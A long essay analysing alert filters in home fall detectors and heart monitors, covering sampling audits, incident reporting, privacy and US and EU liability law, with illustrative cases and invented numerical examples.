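A log helps only if someone treats its entries as warnings. iRhythm's system automatically created tickets when a wireless unit had been out of contact for four or 24 hours, but FDA inspectors criticised the company for not classing the tickets as complaints.

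It would help if the occupant could read the log herself. A heart-failure implant from Abbott offers a partial precedent. *FDA Approves New Capabilities for Abbott's CardioMEMS HF System* (Hodson, 2026) reports that American care teams will be able to let patients see the implant's pressure readings on their phones. The readings don't show which alerts a clinic never received, but a similar screen could list them. An occupant with advanced dementia could make little use of it, so someone else would need access too.

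### Reviewing a random sample

Nobody has time to read every withheld alert, but a monitoring service could check a random sample. Lawyers use this method when software sorts through many documents and discards those that seem irrelevant. In an "elusion test", people read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, by the law firm Hunton, describes a court ruling that such a test was reasonable and proportionate.

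Suppose reviewers look at n withheld alerts and find no real emergency. If the true share of real emergencies is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. The highest value of r that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For n above about 30, the solution is very close to r = 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from the statistician Hanley. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who took a run of operations without a disaster as proof of safety.

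If reviewers check 300 withheld alerts and none was real, the share of all withheld alerts that are real is probably below 1%, which could still mean many missed falls. In the invented example of 1,000 homes, the strict threshold withholds about 13,200 alerts a year that the loose one would send, and 73 of them are for real falls. A review of 300 of these alerts has about a 19% chance of finding none of the 73, and that result would be consistent with as many as 132 real falls. Reviewers would need to check about 540 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

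Finding a few real cases in a sample still leaves a wide range for the total. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an example in which a sample of 1,078 discarded documents contains three relevant ones. The whole pile could then contain anywhere from 60 to 810 relevant documents.

The same arithmetic makes some of the evidence for Medtronic's heart implant filter less reassuring. The Italian researchers found no atrial fibrillation in the 102 episodes the filter removed, but by the rule of three the true share could still be almost 3%. Medtronic's accuracy figures imply that roughly one removed alert in 150 is real. At that rate, a sample of 102 would contain no real alerts about half the time.

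Even when few withheld alerts involve real emergencies, those few can be a large share of all emergencies. The 73 falls are only 0.55% of the 13,200 withheld alerts, but they are 10% of all the falls in those homes that year. A company that published only the first figure would be accurate but misleading about how often its system withholds alerts for real falls.

Random review works worst on the events that the software rates most likely to be harmless. In the invented example, another 37 falls a year score so low that even the loose threshold misses them, and they are scattered among about 715,000 harmless events. Reviewers would have to check more than 55,000 of these low-scoring events to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fall.

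The calculation assumes that the alerts are independent and that reviewers recognise real emergencies, but both assumptions can fail. A few patients may produce most of the alerts, as in the Scottish study of heart recorders, so reviewers should sample people as well as alerts. ACEDS also warns of bias when reviewers know that every item has already been rejected. A monitoring service could reduce this bias by mixing in some alerts that turned out to be real, which would also show how often its reviewers miss a real emergency.

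### Test events, hospital records and notices of changes

A test event checks the whole route from sensor to responder. If Philips had fed known recordings of heart block into its software each morning and checked that they reached a technician, it might have noticed the missing step, as long as the recordings needed that step. Testing a new Zio AT patch would not have revealed the cap, which took effect only after hundreds of events. Dropping a weighted dummy on the bedroom floor at noon shows whether the radar works, but not whether an alert would wake the daughter at 3 a.m. Tests also give staff more alerts to handle, as they did in the Berlin study.

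Hospital records offer evidence from outside the system. If an occupant arrives at hospital with a broken hip, somebody can look up what her detector did when she fell. This would catch many of the worst errors, but it would miss people who got up unaided and people who died at home without anyone suspecting a fall. Hospital staff may also not know how long she was on the floor, which is the harm a withheld alert contributes to most. The maker of a consumer device normally has no access to these records, so the occupant or a health service would have to agree to the comparison.

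A notice of every settings change is easy to send. If turning off Secondary Analysis had sent a message to a second person at Philips, the fault might have lasted only a day. At home, a message could go to the occupant and one other person whenever someone lengthens a delay, removes a contact or switches off a type of alert. It should not go only to the person who made the change, because that person may be the source of the risk.

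Notices can't reveal a setting that was wrong from the start, such as iRhythm's cap or the missing connection to Mr Cauthery's smoke alarm. A notice of a software update would have to include test results for the new version. People who receive too many notices will stop reading them.

### Why incident reports miss so much

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that its medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* gives hospitals and nursing homes 10 working days to report deaths and serious injuries, but doesn't require them to report malfunctions. It excludes doctors' offices and doesn't mention families. These rules don't cover a radar that isn't a medical device.

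All of these duties begin when somebody becomes aware of a problem, so they are weakest for withheld alerts. People also don't reliably report the problems they know about. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across harm related to a medical device, while about 17% had ever reported any. Results varied widely between surveys.

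Companies can also report adverse events late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million manufacturer reports, in which 71% arrived within 30 days and 9.1% took more than 180 days. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. FDA inspectors found that iRhythm had not reported a patient's death within the 30-day limit.

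Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 incident reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Two reports described a remote monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was badly hurt, but two reports don't show how often this happened.

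Babic and colleagues point out that some errors are visible only across many patients. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that alone doesn't show a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Similarly, if a filter's maker says it loses 18 real alerts in 1,000, each lost alert is consistent with that description, so no single case need prompt a report, even if the real rate has risen to 50 in 1,000.

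They suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use. For home systems, these reports could include the number of alerts withheld and the results of a random review. The FDA has begun moving incident reports to a new database that publishes them in real time instead of quarterly. This should help people find reports sooner, but the database can only include incidents that someone reports.

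### The privacy cost of a log

A log of withheld alerts would mostly record harmless moments. In the invented example, each home produces about two fall-like events a day, so a full log would hold more than 700 a year, many of them from the bedroom or bathroom. It would show when the occupant gets up at night and who visits. The 86-year-old woman who hid her helpers from her son would have good reason to keep it from him. An abusive partner could use such a log to track the occupant.

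Most of this loss of privacy is avoidable. There are about 13 alerts per home per year between the strict and loose thresholds, and with a yearly sample of 540, a stranger would see roughly one event from each home every two years. The log could store radar traces instead of video, although reviewers would then find it harder to tell a fall from someone kneeling to look under the bed. Reviewers don't need names or addresses for most of the work. Limiting the log to borderline events would still have a real drawback, because it would leave out the 37 falls that the software scored lowest.

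The hardest choice is how long to keep the recordings. The European rules on emergency calls from cars favour keeping very little, and an occupant might well prefer recordings that are deleted automatically after 90 days. But Philips could offer to reprocess two years of heart data only because it had kept the recordings, the oldest of which were 29 months old when it wrote to clinics. With a 90-day limit, it could have told doctors that something had gone wrong but not which patients' alerts had been missed.

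A sensible compromise would be to promptly review a random sample of recordings, delete most recordings within a few months, and keep the daily counts for years. Counts of events detected, sent and withheld reveal little about one person's life, and a sudden change in them is often the first sign of a fault. An occupant could reasonably refuse to let anyone review her recordings but leave the counts on. The case for keeping recordings longer is stronger for a prescribed heart monitor, because an old episode may still change her treatment.

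### Evidence that would settle the question

A fairly ordinary study could show whether silent filtering is safe enough. For a trial period, a monitoring service would receive every event and check on the occupant, while the filter recorded what it would have withheld. By the rule of three, the filter would have to let through all of about 300 real emergencies to show that it probably withholds fewer than 1%. At the rate of emergencies in the Berlin study, that would take about 2,000 people followed for the same length of time.

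The study would also have to measure what people do with the extra alerts, since an alert that a tired responder ignores is little better than one the filter withheld. Researchers could randomly assign homes to filtered or unfiltered alerts and record how long help took to arrive. If unfiltered homes got help faster and more often, withholding those alerts would be hard to defend. If they didn't, the objection to silent filtering would be much weaker, at least for people like those in the trial.

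Little of the evidence behind current products is of this kind. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. For most devices, neither the clearance summary nor a published paper gave a study design, and the few that did mostly relied on data that had already been collected. Only 6.1% reported safety risks.

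American law provides for studies of devices already on sale. The regulations, in eCFR, the online federal code, include a category for devices used outside hospitals and clinics that provide information essential to keeping a vital function going. A home monitor for fatal heart rhythms might qualify. A bedroom radar sold as a household gadget almost certainly wouldn't, so such a study would happen only if its maker volunteered or a buyer, such as a council or insurer, insisted on it.

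## Who is liable when a withheld alert leads to harm

Suppose a hospital record shows that a detector withheld an alert while its owner lay on the floor all night. She, or her family if she died, may want compensation, and it isn't obvious who should pay. One simple principle is that whoever has the power to withhold alerts should be liable for the resulting harm. A company that picks a strict default would then pay for the harm the default causes, and a son who lengthens a delay would be liable for the extra time his mother spent on the floor.

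Holding whoever controls a setting liable makes sense because they can usually prevent the harm, but it can be harsh. A daughter might lose her savings over one badly chosen setting, while a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Clinicians worry that patients will blame them for missing alerts that a manufacturer's filter withheld.

Existing law only loosely links liability to the power to withhold alerts, and that link is weaker in the United States than it will be in the European Union after 9 December 2026.

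### Carelessness and defects in American law

An injured American mostly relies on tort law, which covers compensation for harm outside contracts and varies between states. To win a negligence claim, she must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed her. A strict liability claim doesn't require proof of carelessness, but she must show that a product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect harmed her. Manufacturers can face both kinds of claim, while doctors normally face only negligence claims.

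Under either standard, she has to separate the harm caused by the missing alert from the harm caused by the fall. She can claim only for what the delay added, such as muscle breakdown or a longer hospital stay, and not for a hip she broke when she hit the floor.

A manufacturing defect, one of three kinds of product defect, occurs when a product departs from its maker's own design, as when a pacemaker leaves the factory without the chip it needs to process heart rhythms. In a fall detector, this would more often mean a broken sensor that registers nothing than a withheld alert.

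A product has a design defect when the maker built it as intended but the design is unsafe, so the defect affects every unit. Courts may ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether its risks outweigh its benefits. They often consider whether there was a safer alternative and what it would have cost. One manufacturer of air conditioning compressors lost a case over an explosion it could have prevented, at no cost, by moving a safety groove from the inside to the outside of a piece of insulating glass.

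Filters, delays and alert thresholds are design choices, so most claims over withheld alerts would probably allege defective design. A claimant could fairly easily argue that a phone call after an unanswered text would have cost almost nothing. It would be harder to show that a lower alert threshold was the safer design, because the company could point to the extra false alarms.

The third kind, a marketing defect, means inadequate warnings or instructions. A radar that ignores falls when a second person is in the room might have this defect if its leaflet omits this limitation. Strict liability makes no difference here, since the claimant has to show that the maker failed to give a reasonable warning, just as in a negligence claim.

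American courts haven't settled whether software alone counts as a product. If it doesn't, someone harmed after a cloud filter withheld their alert might have to prove negligence, which is difficult without access to the company's records.

### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

When a doctor prescribes a device, the manufacturer usually has to warn only the doctor, who must then tell the patient about the important risks. This rule is called the learned intermediary doctrine. For example, the BioSticker, a skin sensor that measures heart rate and breathing, at first required a prescription, so a good warning to doctors was enough. During the pandemic, the FDA allowed sales without a prescription, and the manufacturer then had to warn patients directly.

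The learned intermediary doctrine suits drugs better than alert filters. Medtronic's warning to doctors that AccuRhythm AI could suppress a real episode may well meet the company's legal duty, even if no patient hears about it. But a doctor who passes the warning on can't do much else, because the clinic doesn't normally see the suppressed episodes.

A device's route to FDA approval also affects its maker's liability. New high-risk devices go through the agency's most thorough review, which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The US Supreme Court has ruled that this approval blocks most state-law claims against the maker. An exception covers "parallel" claims, in which the state rule matches a federal one, for example when a company breaks FDA manufacturing rules and a faulty unit injures someone. Federal courts disagree about how broad this exception is.

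A device that the FDA clears because it is substantially equivalent to an existing one doesn't get this protection. The FDA cleared AccuRhythm AI this way, so patients can bring claims over it that they probably couldn't bring if the same filter had gone through full approval. A bedroom radar that no agency has reviewed isn't protected either.

A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that juries in 50 states might otherwise second-guess a careful federal review. But approval doesn't compensate a patient harmed because the filter withheld an alert.

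### A seizure bracelet with chosen contacts

Empatica's Embrace2 bracelet detects seizures and alerts caregivers the wearer has chosen. Suppose a woman has a long seizure while she is alone, and her only contact has turned off his phone. Several people could face claims, and Empatica could argue that the woman was at fault.

She could argue that Empatica designed the bracelet badly because it can't alert a doctor or an ambulance service. The company would reply that it clearly warned doctors and wearers of this limit. In some states, an adequate warning defeats a strict liability claim over the design, though a negligence claim may survive.

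She could also sue the doctor who prescribed the bracelet, arguing that she would never have relied on it if she had known that help might not come. The contact might be liable for not responding, but he would have a good defence if she had never told him that he was a contact or what to do.

Any fault of her own would reduce or defeat her claim. Some states only reduce her damages in proportion to her fault, so if she suffered $200,000 of harm and was 30% at fault, she would receive $140,000. Most states also bar the claim once her fault reaches about half, so at 60% she would receive nothing. A few bar the claim if she was at fault at all.

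The company decided that the bracelet would alert only private contacts, but a clear warning can shift much of the risk to a woman who did no more than enter a contact's name. This is defensible if she could have chosen a bracelet without that limit, but less so if every product had it.

### Clinicians who agree to receive the data

A doctor who prescribes a home monitor has to understand its limits and explain how and when the clinic will look at the data. If nobody watches the data in real time, the doctor needs to tell the patient and would be wise to document the conversation. Telling the patient to call 911 in an emergency may not be enough, especially if the device sends many kinds of alerts and the patient can't tell which are urgent.

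Courts usually judge a doctor's care by what other doctors in the field do, so professional guidance carries a good deal of legal weight. A clinic that answers a Friday evening alert on Monday, as the Heart Rhythm Society's guidance allows, may well have taken reasonable care even if the patient died on Saturday. Its position would be much weaker if the patient had thought someone was watching all weekend.

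COPIC, an American insurer of doctors, describes a dispute of this kind in *Risks Associated with Remote Patient Monitoring Systems*. In March 2025, a 61-year-old woman with heart failure, atrial fibrillation and several other illnesses complained that her cardiologist had neglected the abnormal rhythms on her Holter monitor, a portable heart recorder. She blamed the neglect for a stroke, demanded compensation and threatened to sue.

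The cardiologist answered that he read all the reports bi-weekly, and that his physician assistants checked critical events every day and reported any concerns to him at once. He had also seen the patient after the monitoring period and referred her for a procedure to treat her heart rhythm. COPIC doesn't give an outcome, so the case shows how such disputes arise but not how a court would decide them.

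The cardiologist's main defence was his schedule. COPIC, an insurer, advises clinics to set a regular schedule, agree on how to interpret the data, start with few patients, and avoid relying too much on algorithms that filter what the clinician sees. COPIC gives this advice partly to avoid paying claims, but it would also help patients, as long as someone tells them the schedule.

A clinician can't fairly be called negligent for ignoring an alert they never received. But they might be negligent for choosing a device whose filter they didn't understand, or for not telling a patient about the filter when a single missed episode could be dangerous.

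### A $500 limit on a mother's death

Companies that monitor alarms usually rely on their contracts to limit their liability. Dwight Spengler signed one with the security company ADT in 2004 to protect the home of his mother, Veronica Barker. Cancer of the larynx had left her unable to speak, so ADT gave her a portable call button. When she pressed it in October 2005, ADT gave dispatchers the wrong address. *The Difference Between Injury to Person and Property*, in the alarm industry trade magazine SDM, reports that the ambulance arrived about 16 minutes late. By then her heart had no electrical rhythm, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Court*, and she died in hospital.

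Her son sued for negligence and breach of contract. The trial court found that ADT's duty to send help to the right address came only from the contract, so he had no separate negligence claim. The contract limited ADT's liability to $500, and the court enforced the limit. The judge rejected his argument that a medical call button differs from a burglar alarm because a life depends on it. On appeal, Judge Boyce Martin agreed that the dispute belonged in contract law.

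ADT sent an alert, but to the wrong place. The same reasoning would apply to an operator who decided that the call was a false alarm. The son signed the contract, but the person who pressed the button and died did not.

The trial court relied on the Michigan Court of Appeals' reasoning that an alarm company sells a service for a fixed price and is not an insurer. The appeals court had upheld a liability cap of $250 or six months of monitoring costs after a burglary. In a later case (Justia, 1997), it added that it is hard to separate the loss a failed alarm causes from the loss the crime would have caused anyway. It also acknowledged that its burglary ruling had not specifically addressed personal injuries.

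New York courts have protected alarm companies even when they wrongly dismissed a signal. In one case, a company failed to recognize that burglars, not birds, had set off an alarm. The contract barred the customer's claim because he hadn't alleged gross negligence, a far more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. In another New York case, quoted in a decision on FindLaw, an employee twice failed to respond to a possible burglary despite hourly noise reminders. The court called this "clearly ordinary negligence" but not gross negligence, so the contract's limit on liability stood.

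These were property cases, but contracts have also protected companies after a death. A woman died in a fire at her home in Topeka, Kansas, in 2016. Her estate alleged that the alarm company received two signals during the fire and did not send police for either. IPVM's *ADT Wins Fire Death Suit But Faces Appeal* reports that a federal court dismissed the case in 2018, though the family's lawyer planned to continue. SDM described another lawsuit that was heading for trial because the company had no contract limiting its liability, and recommended such contracts to companies that provide medical alert systems.

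### A case that got past the cap

In *Brown v. MedScope America Corporation* (2023), a federal judge in the Middle District of Georgia was less willing to accept a cap. Loretta Lewis had a chronic lung disease. She and her son chose a MedScope pendant after reading the company's website, which promised that if an operator could not establish communication, "we will dispatch help and notify emergency contacts".

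On 11 December 2019, Lewis was home alone with the doors locked when she couldn't breathe. She pressed the button at 11:42 a.m. and reached an operator at AvantGuard, which answered calls for MedScope. The operator called 911 within half a minute. When the operator switched back to Lewis at 11:45, she heard nothing. The operator stayed on the line for almost 15 minutes without telling 911 or the family that Lewis had gone silent.

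The ambulance arrived at 11:50, but the paramedics couldn't get in and had to wait for a fire crew. They reached Lewis 18 to 23 minutes after arriving. Her heart stopped, and she died three days later. A 911 supervisor testified that the dispatcher would have sent a fire engine immediately if told that contact had been lost, and the family's medical expert believed that prompt treatment could have prevented the cardiac arrest.

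The alert went out quickly, but the operator withheld a later and more important fact, that a woman who couldn't breathe had stopped answering. A system could make the same mistake if it treats an event as closed after sending one message.

MedScope's contract limited its liability to $250, but Judge Clay Land refused to apply the limit at that stage, for two reasons. Georgia doesn't let a company contract out of liability for gross negligence, and a jury could reasonably find gross negligence here. The contract called the $250 "liquidated damages", which in Georgia must be a reasonable advance estimate of the likely loss, and $250 clearly wasn't.

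The judge also found that a jury could hold the companies to a duty beyond the contract. Anyone who undertakes a service that another person needs for her safety is liable for failing to take reasonable care if she is harmed because she relied on it. Lewis had pressed the pendant instead of dialling 911. This reasoning is quite different from that in the Spengler case, although both women had pressed a button and waited for help.

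MedScope could not avoid the claims by blaming AvantGuard either, because it had itself promised to provide the monitoring. This comes close to the principle that liability should follow power, since a company that is paid to do a job stays responsible when it hands the work to another. But the order decided only that the family's claims deserved a trial, which the judge planned for March 2024. The judge also had to view the facts in the light most favourable to the family at that stage. AvantGuard had lost its recording of the call, so the court had few details of what Lewis and the operator said.

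### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It keeps strict liability, so an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. It counts all software as a product, including AI and cloud software, and treats the developer as a manufacturer. It exempts only free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

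A digital service also counts as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer controls it. The Directive's examples include voice assistants and services that use a product's sensors to track the user's health. The Directive therefore covers an AI filter that deletes a fall alert. It doesn't cover ordinary services, so it probably doesn't apply when a human operator mistakes a cry for a cough, and the family would need to rely on national contract or negligence law.

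A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, taking into account the needs of the intended users. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also consider whether it failed to prevent damage. The Directive gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a fall detector seems very similar.

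A missed fall doesn't always mean the product is defective. No detector catches everything, and under the Directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. A filter that loses 1.8% of real alerts, as Medtronic reports for the Reveal LINQ, might be safe enough under this test. It would be harder to defend if it lost 20% in patients the company had never tested.

Warnings protect manufacturers less in Europe than in America. A manufacturer can't make an otherwise defective product safe by listing its dangers, so Empatica's best defence in the bracelet example would be weaker there. Courts must also consider foreseeable mistakes by users, including lapses of concentration.

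The Directive makes claims easier to prove. Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents from its data, which could include a history of threshold changes. The court must presume that the product is defective if the company refuses to comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. If a defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

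Another rule, the most important for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

A log of withheld alerts would be valuable evidence, which gives companies a reason not to keep one. The Directive partly addresses this by presuming a defect when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duty hasn't started yet and may never cover many household detectors.

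Neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability under the Directive, so caps of $250 or $500 would have no effect on such a claim.

The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) applies the Directive to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a detector that reached the market on 9 December. Detectors already on the market generally stay under the 1985 rules.

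### How far governments have got

Governments must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. With less than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, although Lithuania's parliament had passed its act in June.

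Germany has since joined them, publishing its new product liability act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as software suppliers, but a supplier's refusal won't create a presumption against the manufacturer.

In early December, Austria and Ireland were still well behind. Austria's government had consulted on a draft but had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Ireland had not published a draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026), though the responsible department still said it would meet the deadline.

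The delay affects injured people because a directive doesn't normally create duties for private companies until a country adopts it. If an Irish woman buys a fall detector at Christmas and it fails before Ireland adopts the directive, she may have to rely on older law.

Finland and Sweden propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which would make the rule easier to use. Finland will also keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

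Great Britain isn't bound by the Directive and keeps a 1987 act based on the old European rules. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed extending strict liability to software and AI. According to the Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the commission's final report is expected in late 2027, and the government would then have to decide whether to legislate. Northern Ireland has to adopt the European rules under its trade arrangements, but had made no significant progress by September.

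The European Union also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving such rules.

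Italy has acted alone on AI liability. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September, that lets courts presume causation in claims over harm from AI and lets injured people sue the liability insurer directly.

### If the occupant chose the setting

The 84-year-old woman with the wall radar falls at 3 a.m. and lies on the floor until nine. The radar detects the fall but texts only her daughter, who is asleep. The long wait causes muscle breakdown, and the woman spends a month in hospital. She bought the radar in 2027 in a country that has adopted the Directive.

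If she chose "text my daughter only" herself, after a clear explanation, she probably has no claim in Europe or America. The radar did what she had asked. The rule that a warning can't cure a defect doesn't help her, because an option she understood and wanted is hard to call a defect. This result fits the principle that liability should follow power, and it is a drawback of giving the occupant the right to decide.

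If she thought she was only turning off the beeping, her legal position is much stronger. A confusing menu could count as a defect in both legal systems, and European courts must allow for predictable mistakes. The company could still ask for lower damages if she had been careless. The case therefore depends more on whether she gave valid consent than on who touched the screen.

### If a daughter changed it without authority

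Now suppose the radar would have called an ambulance, but the daughter had used her own login to turn off its emergency calls after two false alarms. Her mother could make her own decisions and didn't know the calls were off. The daughter might well be liable for negligence. In England, the Mental Capacity Act's protection for carers wouldn't help her, because her mother had capacity.

Few mothers sue their daughters, so the claim against the company matters more. The company would argue that the daughter caused the harm. In America, that argument could reduce the damages it pays or defeat the claim, depending on the state and on whether the company should have foreseen such a change.

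Under the Directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. The mother could argue that a safe radar would have asked her to confirm the change, or at least told her about it. If the court agreed, the company would owe her the full amount and could try to recover part of it from the daughter, if national law allowed this. But if the radar did ask, and the daughter confirmed the change by pretending to be her mother, there might be no defect and the company would owe nothing.

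If the mother dies, her daughter may inherit the claim and sue the company, even though the daughter switched off the ambulance call. The Directive allows a court to reduce damages for the injured person's fault but does not expressly mention an heir's fault, so national courts would have to decide what is fair.

### If an update changed it

Suppose instead that a software update raised the alert threshold, and the old version would have called for help. The company controlled the threshold and nobody in the house knew about the change, so this should be the easiest case for assigning liability.

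In America, the woman may struggle to hold the company liable. She would have to discover that an update had changed the threshold, show that the new threshold was unreasonable or that the design was defective, and perhaps argue first that software is a product. She would also have to overcome any limit on liability in the terms of service. If a clinic had prescribed the device, the company might argue that it had told the clinic about the update.

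Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software that it controls, including updates. The manufacturer has control for as long as it can send updates, which for most connected detectors would be years.

The company can still argue that the defect was undiscoverable, except in countries such as Finland. Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, says this defence is also unavailable for software and updates, but for these the Directive's text removes only the defence that the defect arose after the product went on the market. The difference should rarely matter for a threshold change, since a company could discover most of the extra missed falls by running the old and new versions on the same recordings.

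An update could bring an older detector under the new rules, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance in a way the first risk assessment didn't foresee and increases the risk. A routine bug fix wouldn't meet this test, but a new filter that withholds many more alerts might.

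### Does liability make companies careful?

Liability can make a company careful only if missing an emergency costs it something. In the invented example of 1,000 homes, the strict threshold avoids about 13,100 false alarms a year and misses 73 more falls than the loose one. At ten minutes per false alarm and an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the company saves about $43,700 a year in staff time. With a $500 cap per person, it would owe at most $36,500 even if all 73 people claimed, so it would still save money by using the strict threshold.

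Without the cap, a single successful $100,000 claim each year would make the loose threshold cheaper. So liability can change a company's choice, but only if some of the injured people discover what happened and can prove it. Philips' missing heart alerts went unnoticed for two years, and errors in a bedroom detector could stay hidden for longer. The European disclosure rules should help people who already suspect something, but not those who think nobody could have known about their fall, because they will never ask.

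Liability may also lead companies to change their promises instead of their products. Much of the case against MedScope rests on what its website promised, and another company might respond by training its operators better or by deleting such promises from its own site. Deleting them would help less under European law, because courts also look at a product's foreseeable use. But the maker of a smart speaker that never claimed to detect falls would still face less legal risk than the maker of a fall detector that missed one.

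Insurance could make companies more or less careful. A company that pays the same premium however many emergencies it misses has less reason to prevent the next one. An insurer that asked for the results of random reviews, and charged more for bad ones, would give companies a financial reason to be careful before anyone sued. Many policies may not be ready for the new rules, since AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns German brokers of possible gaps in cover. Germany's parliament has also asked the government to consider compulsory insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers, which would help someone whose detector came from a small company outside Europe.

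### Does it make them alert too much?

Liability could also lead companies to send every doubtful event to the ambulance service, because a missed emergency can result in a lawsuit over a death, while a false alarm mostly disturbs other people's sleep or wastes their time. The Directive has the same imbalance, since it provides compensation for death, injury and damage to property, but not for a loss of privacy on its own. A false alarm that ended with the police breaking down a door might qualify for compensation, but 200 false alarms that led an occupant to unplug the device would not, unless they had damaged her health.

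Despite this imbalance, makers of heart implants have introduced filters that withhold alerts, even though American law leaves them open to lawsuits. Fear of liability has clearly not outweighed the demand for fewer false alarms. American alarm companies whose liability is capped at $500 have even less reason to fear lawsuits.

Under the new European rules, small companies are probably the most likely to send too many alerts, because they can't limit their liability and may not have enough data to defend a threshold. A small company might send everything to emergency services or stop selling the product. Strict liability doesn't force either choice, since a company can defend its threshold by showing that it gives people the safety they are entitled to expect. Published tests and a technical standard for when a system may withhold an alert would help. Complying with the standard wouldn't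 guarantee immunity, though, because the Directive excuses a company on that ground only if the law's own requirements caused the defect. A standard that merely permitted a long delay wouldn't meet that condition.

### Should a signed waiver protect the company?

An occupant might agree that the system will not call an ambulance, or she might waive her right to make a claim if it should have called one and didn't. The first is a decision about her own care, and it doesn't commit her to the second, which mainly protects the company from its own mistakes.

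The best argument for enforcing the second kind of waiver is that it keeps the price down. A monitoring service charges a modest fee and can't insure every customer's life. Suppose that in the invented example, one in 73 missed falls led to a $100,000 claim. A company with the loose threshold, which misses 37 falls a year, would pay about $51,000 in claims and $43,700 in extra staff time, or roughly $8 a month for each home. Some people would rather sign the waiver and save the $8, and it seems a little high-handed to forbid that.

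However, few customers get that choice. The company writes the clause, and the customer usually sees it among many others while she or her son is trying to get a pendant working. SDM's *Prominent Liability Clause Protects an Alarm Company That Failed to Respond* describes a contract in which the customer promised not to bring any suit over the equipment or services. The court enforced it partly because the wording was prominent and appeared repeatedly. But a customer who could have read a prominent clause may still have had no way to buy the same service without it.

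In English law, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using terms that exclude or limit its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. This rule also covers negligence by human operators, whom the Directive mostly leaves out. A fair rule for home systems might similarly let a company rely on an occupant's informed choice of settings, but not on a promise to forgive the company's errors.

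A waiver is weakest against someone who never signed it. MedScope's clause was meant to cover injuries to any person on the premises. But if a woman's visiting brother collapses in front of her wall radar and the system withholds the alert, it would be hard to justify limiting his claim to $250 because she signed the waiver.

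## Dividing the powers in one household

A court could assign liability more easily if one person controlled every alert setting in a home. Some people want a single controller because they think the occupant should be in charge of her own house and, as Chandra and Navneet argue, able to take back any decision she hands over. The alternative is to split the powers so that, for example, a clinic could propose a change but not make it.

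In practice, one person often ends up in control by accident. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, cites research showing that whoever installs a smart-home device generally sets the terms of its use. In many families, that would be a son or daughter who had time to set it up.

### A year with Mrs Pryce

Mrs Pryce is a fictional 82-year-old who lives alone in England. She has heart failure and has had atrial fibrillation for nine years, so she takes a blood thinner. Her memory is starting to fail, but she can still explain what she wants and why. A hospital clinic reads her heart monitor during office hours. A radar detects falls, and a voice assistant then asks if she is all right. If she needs help, the alert goes to a monitoring service. Her daughter Nia lives 40 minutes away, opened the accounts for the devices, and holds a registered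 health and welfare power of attorney.

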